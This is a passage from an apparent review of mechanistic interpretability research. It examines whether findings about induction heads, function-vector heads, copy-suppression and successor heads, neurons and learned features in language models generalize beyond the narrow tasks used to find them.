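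Basile and colleagues applied the same method to lists of words for colors, sentiments and quantities, and found a separate set of heads for each category. Reversing 16 heads for a category removed nearly all of that category's words from LLaVA's captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Amplifying 32 heads fivefold raised the number of such words by more than 60%. A single circuit for captioning would therefore combine heads that a researcher can change separately, and which of them matter would depend on what the picture shows.

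It is less clear what the heads have in common across datasets. The two digit datasets have the same ten class names, so the method searched for heads related to the same words in both. The heads might recognize digits in an image, or they might promote number words once other components have recognized the digits. Asking the model for the color of a handwritten digit would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads only promote number words, reversing them should do little harm to its answers about color.

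## Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers usually find a component by studying a task that interests them, then ask whether it matters elsewhere. They identify induction heads, however, using a string of random tokens that appears twice. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might nevertheless account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt without any change to its weights.

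### Matching and copying

If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head raises the logit of "Dursley". In general, it completes A B ... A with B. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous token head attends to A and copies information about it. The vector at B now records that B came after A.
2. When A appears again, the induction head's query matches positions whose preceding token was A. It therefore attends to B.
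3. The induction head copies B to the output and raises its logit.

If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. It uses the output of a previous token head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The induction heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit use it to detect a repeated name.

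Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that the same behavior can also arise in another way in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of A and passes on its position, which the induction head shifts forward by one token. They defined induction heads by behavior instead of mechanism, because the mechanism is much harder to analyze in large models with MLP blocks. Under their definition, when a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens are random so that a model can't predict them from phrases it learned in training.

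Many later studies score heads only on their attention. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeated a string of 50 random tokens and measured how much of a head's attention went from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. They averaged this over 1,000 strings to get an induction score from 0 to 1. A head could score highly and still lower the logit of the token it attends to.

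### The evidence for a general role

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text when it has read more of it. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their measure, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference, is

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

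averaged over many texts. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and offered six lines of evidence:

- **Timing:** Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window. At 0.4, the model typically gives the token at position 500 about 1.5 times the probability it gives the token at position 50.
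- **Architecture:** One-layer models made no such jump. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could match on the preceding token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier.
- **Ablation:** In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads.
- **Abstract examples:** In a 40-layer model, some heads that passed the random-token test also did other things. One matched words across English, French and German. Another read lines such as "March fish: 0", in which the number depended on the types of word, and directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type.
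- **Mechanism:** Matching and copying should also work on abstract features, so that a head could complete a pattern from a similar earlier one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) later proved that a two-layer induction circuit can match contexts approximately, though a proof that a circuit can do this doesn't show that trained models use it that way.
- **Continuity:** The measurements looked much the same in small and large models.

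Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP blocks, and only correlational for large models, for which they had no ablations. They also noted that induction heads might form at the same time as other useful mechanisms, because models may be learning to combine heads across layers at that point in training.

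### Two measures with one name

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of this sense but preferred the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

An attention head can matter a great deal for the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 but very little for few-shot tasks, or the reverse. Later parts of a document contain more names and phrases that have already appeared, so a head that copies them lowers the loss at token 500 more than at token 50. But the same head can't complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. Another head might carry the information that the task is to name capitals. If ablating it raises the loss by 0.3 at both tokens, the difference in loss stays the same, but the model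 may no longer answer "Cairo".

### Heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads of this second kind:

1. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token of prompts with correct examples.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was.
3. They ran the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

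In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs on one task is its function vector, and the heads are called function vector (FV) heads. The researchers then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
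| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. They cover only questions that the model answers correctly given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. With the vector and no examples, accuracy on 34 other tasks was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

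The vectors also worked in text unlike the prompts they came from. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. This is good evidence that the vector represents the task and not the layout of the examples. It doesn't show that the model needs these heads, because adding a vector tests only whether the vector is sufficient to produce the behavior.

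The label "function-vector head" also covers more than one kind of head. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the answers in the examples, and found that some of them work against the correct answer.

### Which heads matter for which measure

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They scored every head as an induction head and as a function vector head, then took the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

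The induction and FV scores were still related. In most models, the top FV heads had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and the top induction heads ranked similarly on the FV score. Ablating induction heads could therefore lower accuracy by removing heads that also carry information about the task. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads, and ablated FV heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, replacing their outputs with averages, and tested few-shot accuracy with ten examples per prompt on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to find the FV heads.

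Without the control, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. With the control, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads still hurt accuracy considerably, and the gap between FV heads and induction heads widened as models got larger. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

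The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads lowered it more than ablating FV heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either group had little more effect than ablating random heads. This is in some tension with the original ablations, which also used small models, but Olsson and colleagues removed single heads, while Yin and Steinhardt removed groups.

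The comparison slightly favored FV heads because the FV score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. FV heads therefore unsurprisingly matter more on other few-shot prompts. The finding that induction heads did no better than random ones is more informative because it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the FV heads.

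*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) supports the original claim by citing Crosbie and Shutova, who found that ablating induction heads hurt performance on a range of few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results largely to heads that score highly on both measures.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the controlled ablations at a scale of 3 billion parameters on an ordinary model, a model that grew during training as the researchers duplicated its layers, and a model that ran some of its layers twice. All three showed the same split between the measures. At larger ablation fractions, however, removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, so the balance depends partly on how a model gets its layers.

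Kapl and colleagues also measured the loss at each position after ablating 9% of the heads. The damage from losing FV heads soon leveled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing through the text. In the ordinary model, FV heads still mattered more, even for later tokens. The token-loss difference doesn't show this because it subtracts any damage that is the same early and late. A large effect on that measure therefore doesn't mean that induction heads matter most for predicting late tokens.

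### Heads that change role in training

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the heads at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and FV heads after about 16,000. Many of the final FV heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. The same head can therefore score differently on the random-token test at different stages of training.

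They considered two explanations. Induction might be a stepping stone toward a better mechanism that replaces it, or FV heads might combine induction with another mechanism. They favored the first, partly because ablating FV heads with low induction scores still greatly impaired in-context learning, but they presented it as a conjecture. Testing it requires changing how a model trains.

For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained two models of a billion parameters each, one of them normally. The other, Hapax, saw the same text but received no training signal from any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the training signal and removed most of the incentive to copy.

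Hapax's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the right token. Two of the ordinary model's top ten did too, which confirms that the prefix-matching score alone can mislabel heads.

Hapax could still learn from a few examples. Among tasks that call for an answer outside the question, such as naming a capital, 22 showed a statistically significant difference between the models, and Hapax did better than the ordinary model on 13 of them. FV heads still formed and still mattered. When Sahin and colleagues removed examples that happened to contain the right answer, Hapax did better on 26 of 28 tasks. That result may overstate Hapax's advantage, since a task with two possible labels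 would then have only the wrong one in its examples, which would mislead a model that copies.

An average over many few-shot tasks can hide differences in how much copying helps on each task. In an earlier version of *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), Hapax named capitals better than the ordinary model (42.3% against 29.6%) but was much worse at classifying sentiment (15.8% against 64.1%) and news topics (7.4% against 34.5%). In classification, the right label has usually already appeared in the examples, so a model can do well partly by copying.

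Sahin and colleagues also recalculated the token-loss difference using only positions where copying could not give the right token. The sudden jump disappeared, and the ordinary model improved gradually and ended up statistically indistinguishable from Hapax. The jump Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to reflect copying in particular.

This is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need the usual burst of induction heads. It doesn't fully refute the stepping-stone idea, because Hapax kept one strong prefix-matching head and several weaker ones, and an ordinary model might still use induction heads as a starting point. A stricter version of Hapax, which excluded 52.5% of tokens, won only 7 of 24 tasks in the standard test, but excluding those tokens also removed useful training signal unrelated to copying.

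### New tasks that induction heads can solve

Induction heads do account for some behavior that looks more sophisticated than copying. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) studied a task in which 16 words are arranged in a four-by-four grid. The model is given only a 1,400-word random walk through the grid, with stretches such as "apple bird milk sand", in which each word neighbors the one before. It has to predict a valid next word.

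After about 1,000 words, Llama-3.1-8B gave the current word's neighbors a total probability of about 0.90. Park and colleagues had found that the model's vectors for the 16 words also came to form a grid, and suggested that the model uses this internal map to answer. Arditi proposed that copying from earlier text is enough to predict a valid neighbor. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the two are neighbors, so predicting "bird" after "apple" is always valid.

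Arditi identified the heads on repeated random tokens and set their outputs to zero:

| Heads ablated | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous token heads | about 0.30 |

The internal map survived the loss of the induction heads but not of the previous token heads. Arditi suggests that it is a by-product of how previous token heads work. They add information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbor, so over many repetitions each word's average vector becomes

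new vector = own vector + average of its neighbors' vectors

Applying this rule once to 16 random vectors produced a clear grid. The rule is a simplification, and Arditi notes that it doesn't explain why the map appears only late in the text.

The ablations are good evidence that the heads do on this task what they do on random tokens, but they don't establish that induction explains all of the model's performance. After each ablation, the model still scored above the roughly 0.2 that guessing evenly among the 16 words would give, and without the induction heads it still improved as it read more. Arditi also didn't test whether the induction circuit could do the task alone. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on artificial sequences with a nested structure where, as in Arditi's task, the answer was already in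 the text. Removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, but a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above it.

### Copying meanings and rules

Olsson and colleagues' translation head suggested that induction heads might copy meanings as well as tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models mostly use different heads to copy meanings and tokens. They looked for heads that raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has produced the first. For example, the model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and a head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w" is probably copying the whole word. They called these concept induction heads and found little overlap with the heads that copy random tokens.

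In Llama 2 7B, ablating concept induction heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect copying of nonsense text. Ablating token induction heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either type of head is enough. With 32 token induction heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. The separation between the two types was similar in two other models but less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

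Feucht and colleagues also distinguished concept induction heads from FV heads by patching between translation prompts. When they copied the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model answered with the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Copying the outputs of FV heads instead changed the answer's language but not its meaning. The roles partly overlap, since in both Llama models the same head scored highest as both a concept head and an FV head.

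Some heads seem to apply induction to rules. In one test, each example has three items, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). The items change from example to example, so the model has to learn the pattern. Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* that activations from the heads that represent the rule still worked when copied into prompts with none of the same tokens.

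A later version, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), links these symbolic induction heads to function vectors. Earlier work found that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads largely coincide, with a correlation of 0.82. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With the vector still added, ablating the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy to 65% on ABA and left it at 89% on ABB. The vector seems to replace most of what these heads supply, as expected if the heads produce it.

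### How much the original finding explains

The original claim holds up best on the measure that Olsson and colleagues chose. Induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than FV heads do in most models tested, and the Hapax results suggest that copying causes the sudden jump. But nobody has shown that induction heads account for most of the difference in large models, and their advantage over FV heads shrinks as models get larger.

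For few-shot accuracy, the claim holds mainly for tasks whose answers already appear in the prompt. When a task requires a new answer, the heads that pass the random-token test contribute little in models with more than a billion parameters, unless they also carry information about the task.

How far the induction-head finding generalizes also depends on what counts as induction. Olsson and colleagues proposed a broad version, in which heads match and copy abstract features, and the work on concepts and rules partly supports it. If FV heads perform induction on rules, a good deal of few-shot learning could rely on the same kind of computation. But that computation would mostly happen in heads other than those identified on random tokens, so ablating those would still reveal little about it.

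## Single heads, neurons and features followed through ordinary text

Some researchers pick one head, neuron or feature and record what it does across ordinary text, such as web pages and books, rather than starting with a task. If a role found on a narrow task accounts for most of what the component does in this text, the finding generalizes. Otherwise, the component may have a broader role or several separate ones.

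### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small was known as a negative name mover in the IOI circuit. After "John gave a drink to", it lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer. It was unclear why training would produce a head that works against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, and found a more general rule:

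1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which helps the right answer, "war".

In ordinary text, repeating an earlier word is often a mistake, so the head usually improves the model's predictions by suppressing repeats. IOI is unusual because the right answer is itself a copy of an earlier name, so the same rule made the head look like a component that opposes correct answers.

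McDougall and colleagues first checked the rule on a sample from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which together provide half of its benefit to the model. All three steps occurred in 80% of the sample. They also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on any choice of text. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

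To find out how much of the head's effect the rule covers, they deleted everything else the head does. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Of that output, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token in question. They then compared this restricted head with no head at all:

effect explained = 1 − D(restricted head) / D(head ablated)

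D is the average KL divergence between the altered and original models' next-word probabilities. The rule explained 76.9% of the head's effect across OpenWebText, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where ablating the head made the most difference.

The 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, though that accounted for most of its effect on the loss. The rule doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. Still, the result is better evidence of a general role than a high score on any task, because nobody chose the text to bring out the behavior.

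The rule also accounts for findings on other narrow tasks. When a string of random tokens repeats, some heads lower the logit of the token that an induction head would raise. Head 10.7 scored highest in GPT-2 small both on this behavior and on suppressing names in IOI. The rule also explains some of the self-repair that makes ablation hard to interpret. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, "Mary" was no longer a strong prediction, so head 10.7 and the other negative name mover, 11.10, had less to suppress. The change in these two heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components.

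Evidence from other models is more limited. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads whose weights best fit the attention part of copy suppression were among the three that had the largest negative effect on the right answer in indirect object identification (IOI). McDougall and colleagues saw weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia, and they haven't worked out the mechanism in either case.

### Successor heads and what else they do

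A head can also keep its known role in ordinary text and have other roles too. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn a member of a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They passed tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numerals, days, months and letters, through a model's first MLP block and then through one head's weights. They counted a head as a successor head if it favored the next member over every other member of the sequence for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Head 9.1 of GPT-2 small, which Lan and colleagues found on sequence tasks, has the same kind of role.

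These heads seem to rely partly on a representation of number that different sequences share. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-1.4B and found features for the last digit of a token's position in its sequence. One is present in "2", "32", "second" and "February". A linear probe trained to predict this digit from numerals was also correct for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences.

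Gould and colleagues also changed the head's output by swapping one digit's feature for another's. For example, replacing the feature for 5 with the feature for 7 in "fifth" made the head produce "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, swaps worked 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They didn't work for days or letters, so even on sequences the features explain only some of what the head does.

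To see what the head does elsewhere, Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from its training text, each 512 tokens long. At every position, they replaced the direct contribution of its strongest successor head, 12.0, with an average, and recorded where the model's prediction got worse. They sorted these cases by what the head attended to and which token came next:

| Behavior | What the head attends to | Next token |
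|---|---|---|
| Succession | "A", in "boxazomycin A and" | "B" |
| Acronym | A word in "access points (" | "AP" |
| Copying | An earlier copy of the next token | The same token |
| Greater-than | "first" | "third" |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together made up about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four categories. When Gould and colleagues counted only the cases in which this head helped predict the right token more than any other head, succession was again the most common behavior, but copying almost disappeared.

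Someone who had studied the head only on sequences would therefore have found a real and important role, but one that accounts for less than half of the head's benefit in ordinary text. The number of other roles depends partly on how they are defined. The head's weights favor all later members of a sequence over earlier ones, so the greater-than role may be a by-product of succession. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because abbreviating "access points" doesn't involve counting. The categories are also loose. For example, a case counts as copying if the next token is among the five that the head attends to most, even if that attention isn't why the head helped.

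### How many jobs a typical head has

The successor head seems to be more typical than head 10.7. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 small. For each of the model's 144 heads, they inspected the ten features it contributed to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

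The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and that it helps complete base64 in web addresses, the string of letters and digits that follows "pic.twitter.com/". To test this, Kissane and colleagues wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 raised the loss most on both sets. This shows that the head matters for two tasks with little in common, although the researchers didn't compare it with heads in other layers.

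The 90% figure is much less certain than the result for head 10.2. It depends on one reading of ten features per head, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed what some of the features had in common. The count also gives a rare role the same weight as a common one. McDougall and colleagues instead measured the share of a head's effect, so a head could have a minor second role and still have one main role.

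Heads with the same label can behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small both pass the usual test for induction heads, but head 5.1 mostly needs a match of at least two tokens, so it completes A B C ... A B with C, while head 5.5 needs only one. Kissane and colleagues found examples of the longer pattern in training text and replaced the earlier A with another token, which left a match of only one. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. A test that uses only long repeated strings wouldn't separate the two heads, because matches in such strings soon grow longer than one token.

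### Importance that depends on the other heads

These studies ask what a head does while the rest of the model works normally. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked at how a head's importance changes with the other heads. Their method gives every head a gate, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies its output:

1. Adjust all the gates together to make the correct text as likely as possible, leaving the model's weights alone.
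2. From there, continue the adjustment with slight pressure to open the gates.
3. Return to the result of step 1 and continue with slight pressure to close them.

A head is facilitating if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interfering if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure in both directions, the head is irrelevant to the task.

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, running it ten times for each model and task from different random starts. The table gives the share of heads that counted as facilitating, as a range across the four models.

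| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. So a model has many sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, much as repeated searches on the copying task returned different circuits that worked equally well. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role isn't fixed, and that it may help or hinder depending on which other heads are active.

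That conclusion is right about a head's importance, but the head may still compute the same thing each time. For example, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name much less once the name movers are gone, yet it follows the same rule throughout. A gate shows only whether a head's output helps, so we can't use it to tell whether the head's function has changed or has only become more or less useful.

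Some sets of attention heads did carry over to new tasks. Nam and colleagues fitted gates on the heads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that stopped it from learning five tasks from examples but let it follow written instructions for them. They then tested the gates on a sixth task, repeating this with each of the six tasks held out. Accuracy with examples fell to zero on the held-out task, while accuracy with instructions held up well for three of the six. When they fitted the gates to block instructions and preserve learning from examples, accuracy with examples held up for four of the six. The heads that work out a task from examples therefore seem to be used in many tasks, but sometimes the model also needs them to perform the task.

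### The BERT illusion

Researchers have most often described neurons by collecting the text that activates them most strongly and looking for a theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that the theme can depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected a BERT neuron's top sentences separately from several datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. Within one dataset, the theme was often obvious enough that a reader would confidently say what the neuron represented, but the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset had a different theme that seemed just as clear.

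Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to two causes. Each dataset covers only a small part of the sentences people might write, so it may contain only some of the things that activate a neuron. BERT also gives similar sentences similar internal vectors, so the few sentences that activate a neuron most tend to resemble each other even if the neuron responds to something much more complicated. Directions that combine several neurons produced the same illusion. They recommended testing any explanation on more than one dataset, and this advice applies equally to a neuron found on a narrow task.

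### Do neurons have one job after all?

Results like these, along with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars, persuaded many researchers to study learned features instead of neurons. Nick Cammarata, who helped describe that neuron in *Zoom In*, now thinks this was a mistake. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, he attributes the neuron's behavior to a V shape that cats and cars share.

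*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can output positive or negative numbers, and the audits treat these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. By contrast, in a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

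The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as ordinary growth into related patterns rather than an arbitrary mixture, which may well explain how the neuron came to respond to all three. But a researcher who had found it with sentences about home repairs still couldn't have predicted its response to "iy", so even a neuron with a coherent history can mislead someone who studies it on one kind of text.

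The figure also depends on the cutoff below which the audit ignores activations, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds, more weakly, to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. This may partly explain why the audits and the BERT result differ. The sentences that activate a neuron most in a small dataset can be only moderate activations compared with those in a large one, so lists of top sentences from narrow datasets may consist largely of the weaker responses that the audits discount. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the BERT experiment on a model like Qwen.

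A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each run, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which components drive them and which use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that was far more important than the rest.

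They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted the neuron's behavior on other text. Using the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because a passage about Colorado, for example, usually looks different from a random one. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

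Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. On a dataset of weather reports, it might look like a tornado neuron, as in the BERT illusion. They present evidence that such cases are uncommon and that a large and varied sample of text can expose them.

The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, using the share of neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so anyone trying to explain a single prediction would have more of them to examine.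 This has less bearing on whether each neuron has one job.

Other researchers are more skeptical of the whole program. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Successfully describing each neuron could still leave most of those workings unexplained, because a list of descriptions doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

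### What a neuron adds

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, mainly studied what it contributes to the output. The two approaches can lead to different descriptions of the same neuron. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A researcher who collected the text that activates this neuron would see two unrelated subjects. An automated description of its inputs doesn't mention "John".

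In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so if that vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time. The low rate therefore suggests that such mixing is rare. A neuron can still promote different things at different times, mainly because positive and negative activations add opposite vectors.

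This result suggests that a finding about a neuron's output is more likely to hold elsewhere than a finding about its inputs. So the horse neuron in GPT-J could respond to several unrelated things and still have one consistent effect. This is compatible with the BERT illusion, because a neuron can add the same word in many unrelated contexts and a narrow dataset will show only some of them.

Neurons identified this way were also useful for new purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

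Sparsity may not be a reason to prefer either neurons or learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that the two kinds of circuit were about equally specific to a task.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues by pointing out that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behavior in unexpected situations, including some unlike the training data. If a description of a neuron holds across billions of tokens of ordinary text, there is good reason to expect the neuron to behave similarly in more ordinary text, but less reason to expect this in situations that such text rarely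 contains.

### Features found in ordinary text and used on a task

Learned features can help apply findings from ordinary text to a task, or from a task to ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues used ordinary text to study the IOI circuit, which depends on information about the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues hadn't determined what that information was. Three features in the output of layer 5 noticeably affected the answer. In ordinary text, all three responded to repeated words that had earlier come just before or just after "and". Kissane and colleagues therefore proposed that the circuit records which side of "and" the repeated name was on, as in "Mary and John".

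They tested this without using the features. At the second mention of the subject, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from a prompt that had different names and extra filler text, but had the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. When the new prompt differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends partly on the word "and", which appeared in all of the original prompts, and varying only the names and places could not have revealed this.

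### The same addition inside other text

The clearest example in the other direction comes from Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a second network to stand in for the model's MLP blocks using features that are mostly inactive at any moment, then traced which features influence which. On the prompt "36+59=", they found two main paths to the answer:

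1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and together they indicate a total somewhere around 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.
3. Later features combine the two. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

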